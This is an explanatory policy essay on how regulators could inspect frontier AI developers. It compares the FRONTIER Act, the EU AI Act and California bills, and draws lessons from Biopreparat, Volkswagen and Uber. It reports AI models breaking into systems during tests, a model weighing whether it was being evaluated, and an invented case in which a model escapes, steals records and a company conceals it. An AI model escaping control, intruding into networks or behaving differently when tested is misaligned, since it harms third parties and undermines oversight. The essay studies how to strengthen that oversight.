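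Penalties for leaks help enforce these limits. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year and lose the job. That is a mild penalty for leaking a training method that might be worth billions, and prosecutors first have to find out who leaked it. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration, made more than $3.7 million by trading shares on confidential information about drug approvals. Investigators matched the trades to records of what Liang had opened in the agency's database, and in 2012 a judge sentenced Liang to five years in prison. Without those records, investigators might not have been able to show that Liang had traded on confidential information.

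### When one safeguard weakens another

Good records are therefore essential, but investigators also have reason to hide their work from the developer. If the EU makes a developer switch off its logging of the Commission's access, for example, the company may be unable to show that an evaluator copied something unrelated. A sealed log held by a court or an auditor would guard against dishonest officials as well as thieves, provided the developer could eventually read it. The developer would learn of any abuse late, but officials would know from the start that it would see what they had done.

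A quick appeal creates a similar conflict. To contest an order, a company needs to know the reasons for it, and those reasons may identify a whistleblower. The company may also delete files while the appeal is pending. After FBI agents searched the office of Michael Cohen, Trump's lawyer, in 2018, a retired judge examined the seized material and withheld the legally privileged part from prosecutors. AI inspectors could likewise copy a developer's logs at once and seal them, then wait for a judge to decide which ones they could read. This would protect the evidence and let the company object before inspectors read it. If a model had escaped onto the internet, inspectors would need the logs immediately, so a judge could let them read first and rule afterwards on what they could keep.

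Harsh penalties for leaks can also protect officials who abuse their access. The public learned about the hidden antennas in Iraq because people who knew of the operation talked to reporters, and some of them probably broke secrecy rules to do it. An inspector who discovers a colleague passing a developer's secrets to an intelligence agency or a competitor needs a safe way to report it. The law should exempt disclosures to a judge or an independent watchdog from these penalties, and let the watchdog tell the developer what officials took.

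## How could a developer defeat an inspection?

Inspectors can have every legal power they need and still fail to find what they came for. Iraq kept information from UN inspectors for years by moving its files before they arrived, but a company doesn't need a state's security services to defeat an inspection. The Soviet Union, Volkswagen and Uber all defeated official checks, and each time people outside the inspection revealed the full story.

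### A guided tour of Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and kept developing such weapons, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency with at least 30,000 employees. American and British intelligence agencies strongly suspected this by the mid-1980s, but their governments challenged Moscow directly only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989 and described the programme.

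President Mikhail Gorbachev invited an American and British team to visit. The two sides negotiated over which institutes the team would see, each site's boundaries, and how long the visits would last. The talks gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The team toured four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, its hosts kept it out of the plague laboratories, claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

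In September 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed, Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site on 24 hours' notice. The parties then argued over what counted as a site. Where two organisations shared a location, Russian officials counted them as separate sites and would open the second only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. Military laboratories stayed closed. Russia demanded visits in return, and the drug company Pfizer accepted them only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The American drug industry's anger later contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject an inspection system for the convention.

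The visitors still saw a good deal, including aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. They knew what to look for because Pasechnik had told them. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part in the early visits on the Soviet side, defected in 1992 and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors.

The Soviet hosts succeeded as far as they did because they controlled when visitors came, where they went and who spoke to them. A developer that receives inspectors by appointment has the same advantages. A law could reduce them by defining a site by the work done there, regardless of which company holds the lease. Openness can also help an innocent host. When Russian officials visited Evans Medical in Liverpool in 1994, suspecting that it made anthrax, the company gave them considerable access and showed that it had never done any prohibited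 work there.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, but found they could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would want to buy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested cars in a laboratory using a published driving pattern. The engineers wrote software that recognised the pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

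A published test gives every carmaker the same conditions and lets it check its own results, but it also meant that Volkswagen knew exactly what its cars had to pass. The EPA spot-checked a few dozen cars a year and found nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and published their results in March 2014.

Volkswagen then misled regulators for another 18 months. It gave them data that pointed to innocent mechanical faults, and issued a software update that it described as an improvement but that turned the emissions controls off sooner in normal driving. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that the company confessed in September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators had demanded an explanation. The regulators had strong leverage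 by then because they were refusing to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained.

### Uber's locked computers

Uber's offices abroad relied on company servers elsewhere, so Uber could remotely control what investigators saw. In May 2015, about ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority entered its Montreal office with a warrant. Managers alerted headquarters in San Francisco, where staff logged off every computer in the Montreal office, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber’s Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* (2018). Leaked documents obtained by the *Guardian* and shared with ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, show that Uber cut access the same way during raids in six other countries.

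Uber confirmed in 2018 that it had used such a tool and said it had stopped (*Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US*, 2018). A spokeswoman for its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told ICIJ that the system deleted nothing, protected customers' privacy and trade secrets, and had the approval of Uber's lawyers. The privacy concern has some merit, because a computer connected to a company's whole network may show investigators far more than their warrant covers. But Uber could have asked a judge to seal the disputed files instead of locking the computers and deciding for itself what the authorities could read. A Quebec judge wrote that Uber had wanted to "shield evidence of its illegal activities", as Bloomberg Businessweek reported, and upheld the search (*Supreme Court Rejects Uber’s Appeal of Revenu Quebec Financial Data Seizure*, 2017).

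The outcomes of two raids on Uber in 2015 depended heavily on the first few minutes. In Brussels, police stopped staff from contacting headquarters, so Uber had no chance to cut access. In Paris four days later, the screens went black soon after the raid began, Business Reporter found. A frontier developer's logs and weights are also stored on remote computers, so inspectors who enter its head office may still be unable to reach them.

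### What is particular to AI

An AI developer can make inspection harder by training a model in one country, keeping the records in another and serving customers in a third. A large data centre takes years to move, but research projects and files can be moved faster. Governments can respond by making access a condition of doing business. For years China stopped the American audit regulator from inspecting the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. A similar rule for AI could block all of a developer's sales in a country if it refused access, so that it could not avoid the rule by keeping one suspect model in-house.

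The West Virginia researchers who exposed Volkswagen could test a car without the company's permission, but nobody outside a developer can test an unreleased model that exists only on the developer's servers. Even a model about to be released may escape official testing where that testing is voluntary. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

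The volume of records can defeat even a search made in good faith. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins by its models missed a group of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the group only while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first pass through about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to spend one minute on each flagged transcript. A developer with something to hide could therefore hand over everything an inspector asked for and still have a good chance that nobody would read the important part.

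The model may also notice an inspection. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of a pre-release test. Volkswagen's engineers had to build software to recognise a test, but a model may learn to recognise one without anyone at the company intending it. In that case, a misleading pass is not fraud, and the threat of a fine will not prevent it. The regulator needs to know how much the model's suspicion changes its behaviour, and a law could require the developer to provide an estimate. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic provides little or no such estimate.

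### Auditors who depend on their clients

A skilled auditor could overcome some of these difficulties, but Illinois' SB 315 and the White House Accord both let developers hire their own auditors. An auditor who reports a serious problem may therefore be more likely to lose next year's contract than one who overlooks it.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) studied this conflict in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the private firms that measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. AI auditors have more room to be lenient, because whether a company monitors its agents adequately is partly a matter of judgment, and no audit yet reaches the assurance level needed to rule out deception.

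### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows how inspections and fines work together. Suppose one visit finds a hidden breach with probability *p*, a company receives *n* independent visits, and the fine is *F*. Then:

expected penalty = *F* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If each visit independently has a 0.3 chance of finding a breach, four visits will find it with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. The EU's AI Act caps fines for the largest companies at 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion would pay $1.5 billion if it were fined the maximum. Its expected penalty is therefore about $1.14 billion, and if it cares only about money, it will cheat whenever it expects to gain more than that.

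The gain could easily be that large. If an honest report delayed a new model by three months and reduced sales by 10% in that time, the company would lose $1.25 billion in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, but a developer that feared falling permanently behind a competitor might value those three months at much more.

Advance notice lowers the expected penalty because it gives the company time to prepare. The chances for a single visit in this table are invented to show the effect:

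| Notice | Chance that one visit finds the breach | Chance over four visits | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.76 | $1.14 billion |
| One day | 0.15 | 0.48 | $0.72 billion |
| One month | 0.05 | 0.19 | $0.28 billion |

To restore the original odds, the regulator would need nine visits with a day's notice, or 28 with a month's.

The least realistic assumption is that the visits are independent. If a company has hidden something where inspectors don't look, the fourth visit will probably miss it for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, all four visits succeed or fail together, so the chance of detection stays at 0.3 and the expected penalty falls to $450 million. Sending different teams with different methods would make the visits more independent. The calculation also assumes that the regulator always imposes the maximum fine and wins in court.

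Companies also don't calculate expected penalties so neatly. Volkswagen's settlements in the United States came to about $20 billion, according to the Justice Department's figures. But if its managers had put the chance of discovery at 1%, the expected cost would have been only $200 million, even if they had been certain that discovery would lead to a bill of that size. The people who decide to cheat may also expect the company to pay, which is a reason to punish individuals. American prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017, and a judge later sentenced one of them, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison.

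### Countermeasures and their record

Surprise visits have a mixed record. The Russian laboratories that received a day's notice were clearly ready for their visitors, and Uber's Paris office needed only minutes to get ready. The Brussels police did better because they controlled communications as soon as they arrived. When its inspectors arrive, an AI inspectorate would need to do the same for data by ordering whoever runs the developer's servers, often a cloud company, to preserve the logs.

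Surprise has worked well in emissions testing. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA sent carmakers a letter (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*) telling them to expect extra tests under any conditions that might reasonably occur in normal driving. It kept the details secret. An EPA official told reporters that carmakers "don't need to know," according to Good Morning America. The wider testing exposed undisclosed software in about 104,000 Fiat Chrysler diesels, and the EPA accused that company in January 2017. Regulators could likewise publish the standards an AI model must meet but keep the test questions secret.

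In private interviews, staff can reveal what managers would rather conceal, as the technical staff at Koltsovo did before their superiors corrected them. But they need to feel safe talking to inspectors. In early 2003 many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder. An engineer at an AI company has much less to fear, but may still say little in front of the company's lawyer, who represents the company and not the engineer. A law could let employees bring their own lawyer and give what they say the same protection as a whistleblower's report.

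A duty to keep records lets a regulator punish a gap in them without proving what the missing records contained. Since 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission has fined more than 100 financial firms over $2 billion in total because their staff discussed business on messaging apps that the firms did not archive. The fines show how widely people had ignored the duty. AI developers could deposit with the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if someone altered them. The fingerprint would not reveal activity that the developer had never logged.

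Regulators can also fine companies for obstructing an inspection. In 2008 the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million after inspectors found a broken seal on a room where they had left documents overnight. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because an employee had deleted messages during an inspection. Such fines deter obstruction only if they would cost the company more than the hidden evidence would. An AI law should therefore set the maximum fine for obstruction at least as high as the maximum for the underlying breach, as the EU's AI Act does.

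The best experimental evidence concerns auditors. For two years, Duflo and colleagues changed the audit rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions of Gujarat. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and had an independent agency recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants falsely appeared to comply, and the plants reduced their pollution. The state regulator then began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Because these changes were made together, the effect of random assignment can't be separated from the effects of the central fund and the rechecks. An AI regulator would also have far fewer qualified auditors to choose from, and some already work for the developers. The regulator could start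 by paying auditors from a levy on the whole industry and sending a second team to repeat part of each audit.

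## Which laws have been proposed, and how would each handle a real suspicion?

Most of the AI laws now proposed in the United States would rely on private auditors, with more government control than the White House Accord provides. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law requiring embedded evaluators. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would send in government-licensed verifiers. California's Assure Act would place auditors inside major developers (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Only the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, would have federal officials examine a model themselves.

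| Proposal | Who would get access | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators, outside testers and auditors | Government could block risky training | Outline published in November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary could suspend development, release or internal use | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
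| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department officials | A developer that did not cooperate could not release its model | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Assure Act | Outside auditors | State officials could halt training in an emergency | Introduced in California on 7 December 2026 |

The two federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so the Assure Act is unlikely to apply before 2028.

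### Amodei's five principles

In his essay, Amodei proposes a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

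Evaluators who worked at a company all year would have a good chance of noticing a model the company had not declared. But Amodei calls the plan "an early outline", and a bill based on it would need exact rules for disputes. For example, it would have to specify whether an evaluator could demand a file that the company's lawyers wanted to withhold, and who would decide.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill has four more sponsors from both parties (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It turns one part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That wider proposal, a discussion draft from June 2026, would write CAISI, the Commerce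 Department's testing center, into statute (*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office).

A developer's duties under the FRONTIER Act would grow with its size:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to report serious incidents and publish a safety report with each new model.
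- **Large frontier developers** have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit by a firm they hire.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

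The verifier could ask for access to any unredacted records, systems or staff reasonably necessary to its work, including work on models the company uses only internally. It would not need a warrant or an official's approval. It would have to report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time so the company could not edit them first. The company would then publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Federal officials could read the full report and the material behind it, and could challenge redactions they considered too broad.

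A company that refused access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the US attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply. In its report, the verifier would also have to describe any important limit on what it saw.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials no right to enter a laboratory and no new subpoena power. Their main investigative tool would be the ad hoc assessment, an extra inspection by a licensed verifier. A new under secretary of commerce could order one at any time, for instance after a serious incident. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill because it provides for the under secretary's appointment only in a list of definitions and sets fees that would cover only the cost of registering developers. If Congress provided no other money, the office might struggle to check the verifiers'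 work.

The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Few firms might accept the work otherwise, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would remove one reason for verifiers to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main one.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use if the secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". This generally means a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. This might have prevented the Commerce Department from using a vague letter to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. But an administration could still give a different reason for restricting a model, such as foreigners' access to American technology.

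### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make the Energy Department, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, responsible for testing. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join the department's evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Officials could make such a request without suspecting anything. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

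This is the deepest access to a model in any of the American proposals, but it suits testing better than investigation. Officials with the weights could find out what a model can do but might not learn who at the company knew about an escape. The ban on release would not affect a developer that planned to keep the model in-house. The department would also hold copies of many companies' weights, which could be stolen or misused. Testing could be classified, so the public might learn little from it.

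### California's new bills

The Assure Act would also extend California's rules to more companies and to model development, Washenko reports. It would include a power to stop training, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). California has already started organising a supply of auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on private verification bodies, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

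Other bills introduced on the same day concern AI that improves itself. State senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of computing power that leading developers use for such work. These developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computers, which independent evaluators would check (The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026)). The state's Office of Emergency Services could also delay the internal use of a new model. Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause on self-improving AI and, in a separate measure, continuous oversight by outside evaluators, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

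The FRONTIER Act would block much of this by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. That list does not include whistleblower protections, so California could probably keep that part of SB 53.

### The arguments over compulsion

Supporters of compulsory access think that transparency laws let developers choose the standards they are judged by. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification California would enforce its law only in "fairly egregious cases". The group added that a company could comply by announcing that it did essentially nothing about a risk, or drop a promise by publishing a new policy. Californian officials can point to Attorney General Rob Bonta's November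 lawsuit against OpenAI, but it followed break-ins that were already public, which is roughly what the group predicted.

Bonta also supports Becker's bill, as do the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. At the bill's launch, Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to act.

Developers disagree about regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluation, government power to block dangerous releases, and fines tied to worldwide revenue. It would also require developers to give a designated agency details of their security on request. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the company's own framework. OpenAI, by contrast, opposed SB 53, along with the Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, and wanted a national policy instead (CalMatters' *Require AI to test for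 'catastrophic' risk*).

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly justified. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting a serious incident, and may define one differently. A company should not have to compare statutes while dealing with an escaped model. But a single national deadline would solve that problem without removing the states' power to inspect. The industry's response to the FRONTIER Act would also test its argument, because the act offers a single federal standard that includes compulsory access.

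The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the September 2026 accord left companies to hire their own auditors. This approach lets companies start quickly and adapt their methods as the technology changes. But if a company stops cooperating when an auditor gets close to something embarrassing, no official can make it continue.

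David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. On this view, a rich company asks for expensive rules because its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them.

The bills' thresholds partly address the charge. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a company that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would need a licensed verifier, so a start-up would avoid that cost. The rules Anthropic proposes would likewise apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. However, the under secretary could raise the thresholds but never lower them, so if better methods let a small company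 build a dangerous model cheaply, the government would need a new law to cover that company.

Capture is a more serious danger in the choice of evaluators. The largest developers already know most of the people qualified to inspect them, and have helped shape how those people work. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and disclose their funding, but each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to take that choice away from developers, but a weaker one to have no inspections, since a company that inspects itself has even more control over the result.

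Critics such as Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, reject self-policing altogether. Companies competing for customers have an obvious reason to judge their own precautions adequate. Developers can reply that they have much more expertise than most regulators, and that Anthropic found its own break-ins without an inspector. Those points support using what companies find, but OpenAI's silence about the German wiki shows that companies may not disclose it.

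### An invented case

Suppose a San Francisco company has annual revenue of $20 billion and sells a chatbot in Europe and the United States. It also uses a stronger model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, that it has never released or mentioned to a regulator. On 1 March this model escapes from a test, enters a Dutch shipping firm's network with stolen passwords and copies customer records. No one is harmed, and the Dutch firm doesn't notice the intrusion. The company repairs the test environment, labels its internal report as confidential legal advice and tells no one about the incident.

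On 1 June an engineer who maintains the company's servers decides to speak up. The engineer knows the report's title and where the logs are, but has not copied the report or the logs.

### The tip under EU law

The engineer can report anonymously through the AI Office's encrypted channel. Officials there decide what to do and should normally report back within three months. If they find the tip credible, they can send the company a request for information. The request should cover every incident report from the past year, because asking for one by title would reveal that an insider had talked.

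The company will first argue that the AI Act does not cover a model it has never put on the market. If the Act does apply, the company should have notified the Commission of the model within two weeks of learning that it would cross the threshold for systemic risk. The company will also dispute whether the theft was a "serious incident" that it had to report. The label on the internal report may help less than the company hopes, because EU courts do not protect advice from in-house lawyers in competition cases, and the Commission would probably take the same view here.

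At least eight weeks after asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, the Commission was still assessing their answers. At a similar pace, it might not know until autumn whether this company's answers were good enough. If they were not, the Commission could order an evaluation after consulting the AI Board. Its experts could then study the model, but they could not question the managers who buried the report or search the company's offices for it.

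The company could challenge the order in the EU's General Court. The order would remain in force unless a judge suspended it, but a ruling could take more than a year. The inquiry is most likely to stall at this stage, over whether the Act covers the model. If the Commission won, its main sanction would be a fine of up to $600 million, or 3% of the company's turnover.

### The tip under American law

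No federal agency has the job of receiving this tip. The engineer's best choice is probably California's attorney general, who has no deadline to reply. It is uncertain whether SB 53 protects someone who maintains servers. The law lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but it does not list that office as a recipient of employees' protected disclosures.

The attorney general then has to identify a possible breach of the law. The escape itself may not violate SB 53, because nobody was hurt. A better approach would be to compare the company's conduct with its published safety framework and with the confidential summaries it must send the state about risks from its internal models. If the company assessed the model's dangers but left them out of those summaries, it may have broken the law.

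The attorney general can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, but needs a court order if the company refuses to comply. That dispute could last for months. The company would claim that legal privilege protects its report. American courts might agree, but privilege would not protect the logs or the facts in them. Because the state knows where the logs are, it could demand them specifically and ask the court to stop the company from deleting them. As a rough guide to the pace, California sued OpenAI about four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

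Federal agencies could give only limited help. The FTC could ask whether the company had misled customers, and Commerce Department testers would need the company's consent. The FBI would need evidence of a crime, which could include lying to its agents. Outsiders might not test the model until the state had sued and a judge had allowed them to inspect it, which could take a year or more. Investigators would therefore probably get documents long before they had any independent knowledge of how dangerous the model is.

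### The tip under the FRONTIER Act

Of the proposals with a full text, the FRONTIER Act would handle this suspicion best, because it covers internal use and lets an official order an investigation without first proving a violation. Suppose the Act is in force and the company already has a licensed verifier.

Its definition of an incident would include loss of control over a model even if nobody was injured, which would remove one of the company's best defences. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The company would have missed that deadline in early March. The penalty for failing to report would be up to $1 million a day, so the company's maximum penalty by 1 June would be almost $90 million, or less than half a percent of its annual revenue.

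The engineer could report the escape confidentially to the under secretary. The inquiry would then proceed as follows:

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | What the company can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tip | Under secretary | None | Nothing, because it does not know about the tip |
| Order an ad hoc assessment | Under secretary | None | The order, by suing under general administrative law |
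| Give the verifier access | The company, or a court if it refuses | "Timely" | Whether the verifier reasonably needs what it has requested |
| Report the findings | Verifier | None | Nothing beforehand, because officials receive the report at the same time |
| Propose corrections | The company | 14 days after receiving the report | Which of the recommended changes to make |
| Judge the proposed corrections | Verifier | 7 more days | Nothing, though the company can explain itself to the under secretary |
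| Answer to the government | The company | 30 days after receiving the report | The verifier's conclusions |

The verifier could read the logs, interview the managers and examine the model. If the company cooperated, it might finish within weeks. The inquiry could stall at the first step, however, because the under secretary must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. An overworked office, or one under political pressure, could leave the engineer's message unread without breaking the law. Changing "may" to "must" would help if the office had enough staff to read the reports.

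The verifier might also be reluctant to find anything. It would already have been inside the company for months and either missed the model or failed to mention it, so by investigating thoroughly it could expose its own mistakes and lose its licence. The bill seems to let the under secretary send another licensed verifier, but does not require it. The government would also have no list of models to check against, because developers would register their owners, offices and contact details, but not the models they were training. The company's regular summaries of risk from internal use might be the only official documents that should have mentioned the model but didn't.

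If the verifier found only the March theft, the commerce secretary would probably have no grounds to stop the model, because stolen customer records are far from a catastrophe. If the model still had passwords to the control systems of several ports and had begun to use them, the verifier might conclude that this posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would then have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could order the company to shut the model down at once, without a hearing if there was no time for one.

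The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, but the secretary could replace it with a renewable 90-day final order. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections, so a mistaken provisional order could keep a model switched off for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

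At the hearing, the company would have the right to see all the information the secretary had relied on. If this included the engineer's message, managers might work out who had sent it. The FRONTIER Act contains no protection against retaliation. The secretary could reduce that risk by basing the order entirely on what the verifier had found in the logs.
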